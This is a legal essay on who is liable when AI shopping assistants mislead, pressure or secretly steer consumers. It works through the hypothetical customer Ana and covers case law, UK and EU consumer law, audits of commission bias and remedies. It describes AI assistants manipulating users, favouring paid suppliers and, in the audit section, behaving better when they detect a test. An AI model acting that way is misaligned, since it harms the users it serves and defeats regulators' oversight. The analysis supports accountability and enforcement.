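A company's state of mind matters more for deceit and unconscionable dealing. It may also matter for undue influence if, as Lord Nicholls thought, it requires someone to have misused their influence. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, argues that misrepresentation depends on human intention and agency, and that autonomous AI systems challenge both. Intention is the smaller problem, because English courts can set aside a contract even for an innocent misrepresentation. But the claimant must still show that the other party, or someone acting for it, made the false statement.

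### What the programmer knew

The leading case on the state of mind behind software is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, in which the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) considered trades made at a price that no human chose at the time. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program that offered ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate, whenever there were too few other prices to go by. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange emptied the market, and the exchange's software bought ether at that price on behalf of customers whose positions it was closing. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

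Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew it. Because a program cannot know anything, and B2C2 learned of the trades only afterward, the judges examined the mind of Mr Boonen, who had written the program. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They found that he did not. He had included the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable. Lord Mance dissented, giving more weight to what a reasonable trader would have recognized as an obvious error.

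The test suits a program that does only what its author specified. The judges stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output. Engineers who train a language model choose the data and the scoring but do not write the replies. If a court considered only what those engineers had foreseen, a deployer would be less likely to be held liable the less its engineers understood the product.

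The judgment reduces this problem by extending the relevant period to the moment of the contract. Someone who learns after programming that the software profits from other people's mistakes, and leaves it running to take advantage of them, has the necessary knowledge. Deliberately ignoring the obvious also counts as knowledge.

Suppose the deployer's analysts notice in March that customers sign up twice as often after the assistant talks them out of consulting a relative, and managers leave the assistant as it is. On this reasoning, if Ana signed up in April, she would have a good argument that the company knew what the assistant was doing, but a poor one if she signed up in January. But a court would first have to extend the reasoning from mistake to undue influence.

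### Reading intention from a company's systems

In a large company, one employee may set the sales targets, another design the training and a third read the complaints, without any of them knowing enough to be at fault. Many Australian statutes attribute an employee's state of mind to the company, but the claimant must still find one officer, employee or agent who had that state of mind.

Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, offers a way to avoid this search. Under her theory of Systems Intentionality, a company's state of mind consists in the systems, policies and practices it actually follows, and a court can identify that state of mind by examining them. Two judges of the High Court of Australia reasoned similarly in *Productivity Partners*, the case of the college that removed its enrollment checks. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Justice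 Edelman explained that a claimant could prove a company's state of mind without evidence about a responsible individual.

According to Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*, the court did not need evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer. It also held an executive liable as an accessory because he knew the essential facts. A deployer's managers could therefore face penalties themselves if they approve a harmful sales system.

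For Ana's deployer, a court would look at what the company rewards, measures and leaves uncorrected. A deployer that trains its assistant on sign-ups, never checks whether customers got a suitable plan and changes nothing after complaints has a system for winning sales at its customers' expense. If the deployer instead tests for pressure and withdraws any model that applies it, a single nasty message to a customer is much weaker evidence of the company's intentions. This approach fits trained models better than the one in *Quoine* because the company chooses the training score as a matter of policy, even if nobody predicted the replies.

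The theory has limits. Bant acknowledges that much depends on how later judges interpret the case, although she thinks two more of the seven judges arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis. The college's managers also knew of the risks when they removed the safeguards. A deployer that never thought about pressuring users has not removed any safeguards, and would be better described as careless than as intending to manipulate.

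### Objective standards in place of intent

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin warn that rules requiring intent could give companies immunity when they act through software that has no intentions. They would hold the people and organizations behind the software to objective standards. The law can presume that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, or it can disregard intention and require reasonable care.

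The standard for Variant B would be whether a reasonable company would have released an assistant likely to talk to customers this way. A deployer could hardly call such pressure unforeseeable now that De Freitas and colleagues have recorded it in five companion apps. The standard is harder to apply to milder persuasion, because courts know roughly what careful driving or accounting looks like but have no settled idea of careful selling. They would probably have to borrow one from consumer law.

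Under California's AB 316, a law in force since January 2026, a company that is sued over an AI system it built, changed or used cannot defend itself by blaming the system for acting on its own, as PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) explains. The law does not make any kind of persuasion unlawful, so Ana would still have to prove that the deployer wronged her.

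### Plain responsibility for one's chatbot

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer without looking for intent. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount later, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

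The tribunal disagreed. Jasper Wong reports in the barristers' magazine *Counsel* that the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and awarded about C$650. Wong notes that the tribunal found a duty of care without citing any authority. Other courts don't have to follow the decision.

The result still seems right, and it is the simplest answer for Variant A. The deployer used the assistant to recommend plans to Ana, so the false recommendation was the deployer's own. By the same reasoning, the remark about her brother in Variant B was also the deployer's, though Ana must still show that the pressure was improper.

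### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a fuller analysis by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement examines unintended harm. Courts need not follow it, but Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

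The UKJT rejected vicarious liability for AI systems. Vicarious liability makes one legal person, such as an employer, liable for another's wrongs, and an AI system is not a legal person. This can be reconciled with the CMA's statement that businesses are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, because the CMA was describing a business's own duties under consumer law, while the UKJT was discussing whether one party's liability in tort can pass to another.

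A claimant therefore has to find fault in what the company itself did. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that, for negligent misrepresentation, the UKJT would look for carelessness in design, testing and deployment rather than in the output. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. On that approach, the company cannot defend itself by showing that the manipulation emerged in training. Ana could argue that anyone who trains a sales assistant on sign-ups should test whether it pressures people.

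Deceit would be much harder to prove. The developer or user must have intended the false output, or been reckless about its truth, and must also have intended someone to believe it.

The deployer of a general assistant might defend itself, as Air Canada could not, by saying that it only passes on what a model wrote. No English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a company's behalf. The UKJT thought that a business probably speaks through the chatbot on its own website, but that someone who merely passes on AI-generated output, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. The defense would be weak if the deployer advertised the assistant as a personal adviser and took $60 for the recommendation.

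The statement is less helpful on pressure. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists negligence and false statements among the claims the statement covers, but not undue influence. The UKJT also expressly excluded the formation of contracts by AI, which Variant C depends on.

### How people come to be bound by contracts they never saw

A machine can make a contract that binds a person who doesn't know about it at the time. A driver who puts money into a car park's ticket machine has a contract with the owner, even if the owner is asleep. The judges in *Quoine* cited that example and a 2007 English ruling on software that issued insurance policies automatically. The insurers had set the criteria in advance, so the policies bound them before they knew the policies existed.

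American states have put the rule into statutes. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 text that every state except New York has adopted, allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. An electronic agent is a program that acts without human review. According to the act's official commentary, the intention needed to form a contract comes from how people program and use the machine.

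The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The Model Law takes effect only where a legislature enacts it, and it was drafted mainly with contracts between businesses in mind. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system to carry out that action. But the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known this.

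In Variant C, Ana uses the assistant to buy energy, and the deployer uses it to earn commissions. For the energy contract, Ana is the natural user, since the assistant bought in her name and the supplier could not see her instructions. The purchase binds her, but that does not make her responsible for how the assistant chose it, and a court can attribute the steering to the deployer.

### Busch's argument that EU law assumes a human buyer

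These rules let commerce run without human attention, which consumer law tries to protect. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Busch (2026) argues that EU consumer law assumes a human makes the purchase, a premise so obvious that lawmakers rarely state it. The premise will matter more if the forecasts he cites are right and agents handle 10 to 20 percent of online sales by 2030. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series. Busch nevertheless wants more regulation of AI agents, so the paper does not seem written to serve its supporters' interests.

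Busch's clearest example is the order button. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an online trader must make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay, usually by clicking a suitably worded button. Busch considers it unclear whether an AI agent can do this for the consumer. Some agents bypass web pages and exchange data directly with the seller's system, so there is no button to click.

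If the trader breaks this rule, the directive does not bind the consumer to the order. In the EU, Ana could therefore argue that she owes nothing under the $420 contract because she never acknowledged it. The supplier would answer that her assistant acknowledged it for her. Few of her other arguments in Variant C apply to the supplier's contract.

Busch wants legislators to clarify that an agent can give this acknowledgment. That would make automated shopping legally secure, but it would also take away Ana's argument. To compensate, he suggests stronger design rules for agents that buy without approval, and possibly "circuit-breakers" that require fresh human confirmation above a certain price or for certain products. Ana's energy plan would not be covered by a $500 price threshold, but it would be by one based on the length of the commitment. That would also suit the risk better, since she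 can stop buying an overpriced detergent next week but would be tied to a long contract.

Agents also raise legal problems when they are the ones being manipulated. If the supplier's website tricked Ana's assistant, the supplier exerted the influence and software made the bad choice. Busch points out that EU law has well-developed rules against dark patterns aimed at people but none that protect agents. Model rules from the European Law Institute would ban interfaces likely to impair a digital assistant's ability to do its job. Without such a ban, Ana could argue that the supplier misled her by misleading her assistant, much as a seller who lies to a buyer's human representative lies to the buyer.

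Busch describes AI agents as a challenge to the foundations of EU consumer law, yet he recommends gradual reform, beginning with guidance on how existing rules apply. Gradual reform seems the better approach because the human buyer still makes decisions. Ana made some when she set up the assistant, and she makes another whenever she keeps using it. The assumption that a human decides fails mainly for rules tied to the moment of purchase, and Busch suggests moving protection to the earlier stage when people configure their agents. The settings in Article 26 of the proposed DFA would provide some of that protection.

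### The delegation as the influenced decision

A lawyer for Ana could follow Busch's suggestion and challenge the standing instruction. The argument would be strongest if the assistant had pushed her to give it, for example by telling her every week that checking each purchase showed a lack of trust. That would be pressure on a human will, and the older doctrines would apply as usual.

In Variant C, nobody pressed her, so she would have to rely on the commissions the deployer hid when she delegated. Her case would be harder if the deployer agreed its first commission six months after she delegated, because it would have hidden nothing when she did. An authority could then rely on her continued use of the service instead.

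The deployer would also argue that Ana would have delegated anyway, since many people accept that free services earn commissions. But almost nobody would give an assistant a standing instruction if they were told that it sometimes chose a worse plan because the deployer was paid for it.

Even if Ana wins, she would undo only the agreement that gave the assistant its authority, and would probably still be bound by the $420 plan. Authority that someone obtained improperly is usually valid until the person who gave it withdraws it, so a supplier that dealt with the assistant in good faith before then would probably keep its contract. The argument would still give her a complaint against the deployer and a way to prevent further purchases.

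### The purchase as outside the assistant's authority

Ana could instead accept the delegation but deny that it covered this plan. The result depends on her exact words and what she was paying before.

| Instruction | Previous plan | Does it cover the $420 plan? |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep my energy costs low" | $450 | Probably, since she saves $30 |
| "Keep my energy costs low" | $400 | Probably not, since she pays $20 more |
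| "Switch me to the cheapest suitable plan" | $450 | No, if the $300 plan was available |
| "Never spend more than $350" | Any | No |

Her argument gets weaker as the instruction gets vaguer, and people hire assistants partly so that they can be vague. She could add that nobody authorizes a representative to act against them. English courts generally read that limit into a human agent's authority, and they could apply it to a deployer that knowingly chose the worse plan to earn a commission. The limit helps her less if the assistant merely searched badly.

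Ana may be bound by the contract even if she shows that the purchase broke her instructions, because the law also protects an outsider who reasonably relies on the appearance of authority. The supplier saw an assistant that Ana had connected to her account and that held her address and payment details, but it did not see her $350 limit. The judges in *Quoine* thought the traders had accepted whatever their programs did, at least within the programmed parameters, and had chosen not to reserve a right to review the deals. A supplier would argue the same about Ana, although she is a household customer and the *Quoine* traders were speculating on an exchange.

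As with undue influence, her position would improve if complaints from other customers gave the supplier reason to suspect something. Where a legislature had enacted the Model Law, its exception for surprises would lead to a similar result. Sector rules may help her more. American telephone regulators have long banned "slamming", or switching a customer's provider without permission, and many states with competitive energy markets have similar bans. These rules usually require the new supplier to show that the customer authorized the switch. A regulator would have to decide whether a standing instruction to an AI agent counts as authorization.

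### Hidden steering as breach of the service contract

Ana also has an agreement with the deployer, and her simplest complaint is that the deployer did the job badly. Wong expects contract law to govern the relationship between chatbot providers and their users, with a parallel duty of care in tort. What the provider owes would depend heavily on what it claims its product can do. If it sells an "intelligent assistant", a court might hold it to the standard of a human secretary. A competent secretary told to keep energy costs low would not choose a $420 plan over an equivalent one at $300.

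This claim avoids both difficulties with undue influence. Ana does not have to prove that anyone intended to steer her, because choosing the worse plan is poor service whatever the reason. It also does not matter that she was asleep, because the complaint is about the deployer's work, not her decision. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to use reasonable care and skill in every consumer contract for services. Under the Act, what a trader tells a consumer about the service also becomes part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account. A promise to "find you the best deal" could therefore bind the deployer.

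The deployer would have difficulty arguing that a free assistant involves no contract if its terms of service ask users to agree to be bound, and the argument would not remove its duty of care in tort. It would have a better defense if it had promised less, for example by offering "suggestions from selected partners" in its terms. A user who knew this would have little basis for complaining that the assistant ignored non-partners.

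Wong doubts that a general disclaimer should eliminate an adviser's duty, and suggests that courts will consider everything the provider and the chatbot told the user. If the assistant told Ana every month that it was watching the whole market for her, a line about selected partners in the terms of service should not protect the deployer from her claim. The claim would leave her energy contract in place, because the supplier never promised her the cheapest plan.

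## Proof and remedies

Ana can reread everything the assistant told her, but she cannot see why it recommended the $420 plan, what it told other customers, or what the company earned. If collecting that evidence costs more than the $120 she lost, a right against improper influence does her little good unless someone else collects it for her.

### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | What it could prove | Who has it |
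|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | What the assistant said, what Ana confided and where she hesitated | Ana and the deployer |
| Record of the agent's search | That the agent found the $300 plan and left it out | The deployer |
| System instructions | That the deployer told the agent to favor paying suppliers or discourage delay | The deployer |
| Commission agreements and payments | Who paid, how much and for which sign-ups | The deployer and the supplier |
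| Training objectives and test results | That the company rewarded sign-ups and knew that pressure produced them | The deployer, or the AI company that trained the model |

The evidence Ana needs depends on her claim. To show in Variant A that the $420 plan was not the best one for her, she needs the transcript and proof that the $300 plan was on sale that day. She does not need to prove the deployer's motive for that claim, or for a claim of poor service. In Variant B, the transcript records the pressure. But if she alleges steering, she has to prove the reason for the recommendation, which only the deployer's files can show. In Variant C, there may be no conversation about the purchase, only the deployer's record of what the agent did overnight.

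EU data-protection law entitles Ana to a copy of her conversations and of what the deployer has inferred about her, normally within a month, but not to the company's contracts with suppliers. If software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, she can also ask how it reached that decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman had failed an automated credit check for a €10-a-month phone contract, and the CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. That could help Ana in Variant C, but probably not in Variant A, where she made the decision herself.

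A consumer might get more of the company's documents by suing, but not if her claim is small. English courts send most claims under £10,000 to a small-claims procedure, in which each side normally produces only the documents it relies on. American courts allow much broader demands for documents, if the case reaches court.

The records must also still exist. The AI Act's logging duties cover high-risk systems, which do not include shopping assistants. The CMA recommends audit logs but has not made them compulsory. Article 26 of the proposed DFA would incidentally create some evidence through the confirmation of the user's settings that Dolejš describes and the notices about payments. Neither would show which cheaper offers the agent passed over.

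### What an audit can prove

Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 realistic household requests and puts each one to the agent twice, changing only whether the supplier pays the agent's company a commission. The agent recommends the $420 plan 62 percent of the time with the commission and 41 percent without it. With samples this large, chance could move the 21-point gap by only about four points either way. The commission therefore affects what the agent recommends, and a regulator could call that a practice.

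It is harder to say whether the payment affected what the agent recommended to Ana. Assume that a commission never makes the agent *less* likely to recommend a plan. Then the 410 households that get the recommendation without the payment would get it with the payment too. Of the 620 that get it when the company is paid, only the other 210 get it because of the payment:

(62 − 41) / 62 ≈ 34%

Ana knows that the assistant recommended the plan to her and that the assistant's company was paid. On this evidence alone, there is about a one-in-three chance that the payment caused the recommendation. English and American civil courts ask whether a fact is more likely than not, so she would fail to prove it. German courts generally apply a stricter standard, which requires the judge to be convinced.

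Every other customer's claim would fail for the same reason. If 100,000 people signed up after a paid recommendation, the payment caused the advice that about 34,000 of them received, and that advice cost them about $4.1 million a year. Yet if all 100,000 sued separately with only this evidence, none would recover anything on that theory. A regulator avoids this problem because it does not have to identify the 34,000.

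The formula assumes that the commission never stops the agent from recommending a plan, which favors the deployer. If the commission sometimes does, perhaps because the model has learned to avoid paid offers, then it must have caused more than 210 of the 620 recommendations. To get past 50 percent, though, Ana would have to show that the commission prevented a recommendation in more than 100 of the 1,000 cases, which seems unlikely for an agent whose company gains from the sale.

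Under the original assumption, the figure passes 50 percent only if the payment more than doubles the rate. Courts have used this threshold in lawsuits over drugs. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a US appeals court wanted evidence that a morning-sickness pill had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Some AI systems might exceed the threshold. In the e-book experiment, readers chose sponsored books 61.2 percent of the time with a persuasive chatbot and 26.8 percent with a neutral one, which gives about 56 percent by the same formula. The threshold has a rather perverse effect, because a deployer whose agent steers moderately might owe nobody anything, while one whose agent steers slightly more might owe everybody the full amount.

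Ana could strengthen her claim with evidence about her own case. An expert could rerun her conversation many times with the commission removed. If the agent then almost never recommended the $420 plan, the commission probably explains the recommendation she received. A conversation with a human adviser can't be rerun this way, so companies could in principle be easier to hold accountable for software than for human advisers. But the test works only if the deployer has kept the version of the model Ana used, its instructions and the list of offers available to it that day.

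Outsiders would find even the basic audit difficult. They can compare suppliers that pay commissions with suppliers that don't, but those that pay may also be better known or have better reviews. Only the deployer can remove the commission and keep everything else the same.

An audit like this also tests only whether the payment affected the recommendation. Someone must still show that the recommendation affected a purchase. An authority enforcing the UCPD could use sign-up rates for this. To get compensation, Ana generally has to show what she herself would have done otherwise, which is easy when the two plans differ only by $120.

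### Shifting the burden of proof

The law sometimes puts the burden of proof on the stronger party. When undue influence is presumed, that party must rebut the presumption, and a fiduciary who took a commission must prove that the client gave informed consent. Article 12 of the UCPD lets courts and authorities require a trader to substantiate its factual claims, and treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. If they did so here, the deployer would have to show that the $420 plan really was the best one for Ana.

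Broader efforts to shift the burden of proof have made little progress. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and its system's output, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules contain presumptions for technically complex cases, but the rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not losses from a bad bargain.

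The DSA Observatory argues for reversing the burden of proof in digital consumer cases because unfair practices may be hidden in a service's architecture. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the Commission consulted on this reversal as one of five general measures during its review of consumer law.

Reversing the burden of proof would matter most when nobody has run an audit. The deployer could no longer win just by staying silent, and it can test its own agent more cheaply than anyone else. But in the example, the deployer could run the test, produce the 34 percent figure and argue that the payment probably made no difference to Ana. To help her, the rule would have to go further, for instance by presuming that a proven practice of steering affected everyone who received the paid recommendation, unless the deployer can show otherwise from the records of a particular case.

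### What Ana could recover on her own

| Remedy | Who pays | What Ana would get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescission | The supplier | Release from the contract and perhaps $120 back | The supplier did nothing wrong |
| Recovery of the secret commission | The deployer | $60 | She must show that the deployer was a fiduciary |
| Damages | The deployer | $120 | Cost of suing; causation, for some claims |
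| UK statutory discount | The supplier | $105 for a 25 percent discount, $210 for 50 percent | The supplier, or someone acting for it, must have committed the practice |

Rescission is the classic remedy for undue influence, but Ana cannot return electricity she has already used. A court can usually solve this by requiring her to pay what the electricity was worth. If it valued a year's supply at $300, she could leave the contract and get back $120 of the $420 she paid. If it accepted $420 as a normal market price, she could leave but would get no refund. Either way, the supplier bears the loss for the deployer's conduct.

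The secret commission is the easiest sum to calculate. The 34 percent problem does not arise, because a fiduciary is liable for a secret commission whether or not it influenced the recommendation. The customer would usually have to choose between the $60 commission and compensation for her $120 loss, and would choose the compensation if she could prove the loss. The commission is more useful to a large group of customers, who could use the deployer's accounts to support a $6 million claim without examining 100,000 conversations.

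Damages fit the harm best, because the deployer pays and Ana keeps her energy contract if she wants it. They also raise the causation question again, at least if her claim depends on why the assistant recommended the plan. A claim for misrepresentation or poor service does not depend on the assistant's reason. All 100,000 customers received bad advice, including about 66,000 who would have received it from an unpaid agent, so the total loss on those claims is still $12 million.

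### Consumer-law rights in the EU and the UK

The UCPD originally left private remedies to national law. Article 11a, which the EU added in 2019, requires member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices "proportionate and effective remedies", including compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Member states may set the conditions for these remedies. Germany, for example, gives consumers damages only if the trader intentionally or negligently caused them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Ana therefore lacks some of the advantages an authority has, such as not needing to prove fault.

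UK consumers have had more precise rights since 2014, and the 2024 Act kept them when it replaced the surrounding rules. A customer can unwind a contract within 90 days or claim a fixed discount of 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, depending on how serious the practice was. For most purchases, she does not have to prove what the product was worth. She only has to show that the practice was "a significant factor" in her decision, which is a lower standard than proving that she would have refused without it.

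These rights cover misleading actions and aggressive practices but not omissions, so Ana could rely on the false recommendation in Variant A, but not on the missing $300 plan by itself. Her larger difficulty is that she can use these rights only against the trader that sold her the product. They would work well against an energy company that sells through its own assistant. If the supplier were a separate company, she would again have to show that the deployer was acting on the supplier's behalf.

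### Collective actions

The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets approved bodies, mostly consumer organizations, sue to stop a practice, to obtain redress, or both. To get a practice stopped, they do not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was at fault. Once they have produced the evidence reasonably available to them, they can ask the court to make the company disclose more. In a case about an AI agent, a consumer organization could use members' transcripts to show a pattern of steering and then ask for the company's commission data.

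The directive does not create new rights to compensation, so the organization still needs a legal basis such as Article 11a. National procedures also differ. A Dutch action can cover everyone in the Netherlands who does not opt out, whereas German consumers have to register, and few will do so to recover $120 that they do not know they lost.

In England, opt-out collective actions for damages are available for breaches of competition law but not of consumer law. A more general procedure lets one person sue on behalf of others with the same interest. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), Richard Lloyd used it to sue on behalf of about four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without consent, and suggested damages of £750 each. The UK Supreme Court stopped the claim because he had not tried to prove what had happened to each user. Customers of an AI agent would face a similar objection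 if their losses depended on what the agent had told each of them.

### Arbitration clauses and class waivers in the United States

American class actions are better suited to small losses, which is why many companies' terms forbid them. A typical clause requires each customer to bring a separate claim in private arbitration.

In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. California's courts would have refused to enforce the class waiver, but the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode the state's rule. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the Court enforced a waiver against merchants who said the expert evidence would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars. The most each could recover was $38,549. Ana's position would be far worse, because auditing an AI agent also requires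 experts and she is claiming $120.

Customers can sometimes put pressure on a company that requires arbitration by filing thousands of separate claims at once, because the company normally pays most of the fees. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after lawyers filed more than 75,000 demands. Many companies have since added terms that require such claims to be handled in batches.

In Variant C, if the assistant accepted the supplier's terms overnight, it may also have accepted an arbitration clause that Ana never saw. The American rule on electronic agents might bind her to that clause, although she could argue that an instruction to lower her energy costs did not authorize the assistant to waive her right to sue in court.

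European consumers have more protection. EU law treats a term that forces a consumer into arbitration as potentially unfair, and in the UK such a term is automatically unfair for claims of up to £5,000. An arbitration clause between Ana and the deployer does not bind a public authority in any of these places, because the authority never agreed to it.

### How large the fines can be

Assume that the deployer's worldwide turnover is $1 billion, of which $200 million comes from the EU countries concerned.

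| Law | Maximum fine | Applied to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| UK's 2024 Act | 10% of worldwide turnover | $100 million |
| EU's AI Act, for the banned practices | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | $70 million |
| Proposed DFA, for fines by the Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover | $60 million |
| UCPD, for coordinated national cases | Each country's maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | At least $8 million |
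| Australian Consumer Law, for false claims and unconscionable conduct | The higher of A$50 million and three times the benefit, or 30% of turnover during the breach if a court cannot calculate the benefit and this exceeds A$50 million | A$50 million |
| FTC Act | Normally nothing for a first violation; over $50,000 for each violation of an earlier order or certain rules | Nothing at first |

The DFA's 6 percent is lower than the CMA's 10 percent, but the larger change is that the Commission could impose it. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the Commission can currently help coordinate national cases but cannot enforce consumer law itself. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers direct enforcement the real reason for replacing the UCPD with a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. National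 fines would keep the 4 percent formula, or a maximum of at least €2 million where turnover figures are unavailable.

The Commission's power would cover only widespread infringements with an EU dimension. A general assistant used across Europe might qualify, but an energy company's chatbot in one country would remain under the national authority. Xinhua adds that companies from outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU to cooperate with authorities, which would affect most of the large American AI companies.

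A high maximum fine deters steering only if the company expects someone to discover it. Ana's deployer earned $6 million in commissions. If it thinks a regulator has a one in ten chance of discovering the practice, the fine it expects if caught must exceed $60 million to make the scheme unprofitable. If the chance were one in two, the threshold would fall to $12 million, so better detection would deter steering as much as a higher percentage.

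### Could audits and public enforcement close the gap?

Supporters of existing law can accept most of these difficulties and still deny that consumers need new rights. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, makes this argument in its response to the Commission, *Digital fairness* (2025), and calls in the title for "enforcement, not a new law". In *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Goutbeek (2025) reports the same message from Apple, Google and TikTok, but wants stronger legislation against large platforms.

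The industry's argument about proof is fairly strong. In Variant A the conduct is already unlawful, and another prohibition would not help anyone find out what the agent had left out. An authority with good evidence could stop the practice, fine the deployer and, in the UK, order compensation, all without deciding whether Ana was one of the 34,000.

An authority would need more than its existing powers to ask questions. It would have to run matched requests on the agent that consumers use, with its real instructions, and make the deployer switch commissions on and off. The UK has something similar in its separate rules for the most powerful technology companies, which let the CMA require a company to carry out a specified test. Authorities would also have to guard against agents that behave better when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Sibony and colleagues list an anti-circumvention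 rule in the DFA, Article 29, which would ban conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. It could apply to a deployer that designed its agent to behave this way.

Pressure would be harder to audit than hidden steering. Testers could simulate hesitant customers and count how often the agent discourages them from asking a relative. But in Variant B the pressure comes after months of friendly conversation, so a ten-minute test might miss how the agent treats a long-time user. An authority would need real conversations, which contain confidences that users do not want officials to read.

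A retention rule could limit that intrusion. For each recommendation or purchase, the deployer could keep a short record of the user's instruction, the offers the agent found, their prices, any payment and the model version. The record would not have to include the conversation, though the user could keep her own copy of it. The deployer would have to keep the records until the period for bringing claims ends, because Ana may not discover the $300 plan until her contract comes up for renewal.

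Busch suggests going further and building information duties, consent and redress into the technical protocols through which agents trade, so that compliance would be largely automatic. Consumers could then get refunds for mistaken purchases without suing. But someone must first decide who pays for the refunds, and better enforcement cannot settle that question. Busch finds that existing rules provide little guidance on how to divide the loss between the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller.

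Public enforcement would also have to return money to customers, because a fine goes to the state. In the audit example, dividing the $4.1 million loss among all 100,000 customers would give each about $41, too much for some and too little for others. Ordering the deployer to give up its commissions would pay each customer $60, and the only evidence needed would be the deployer's accounts.
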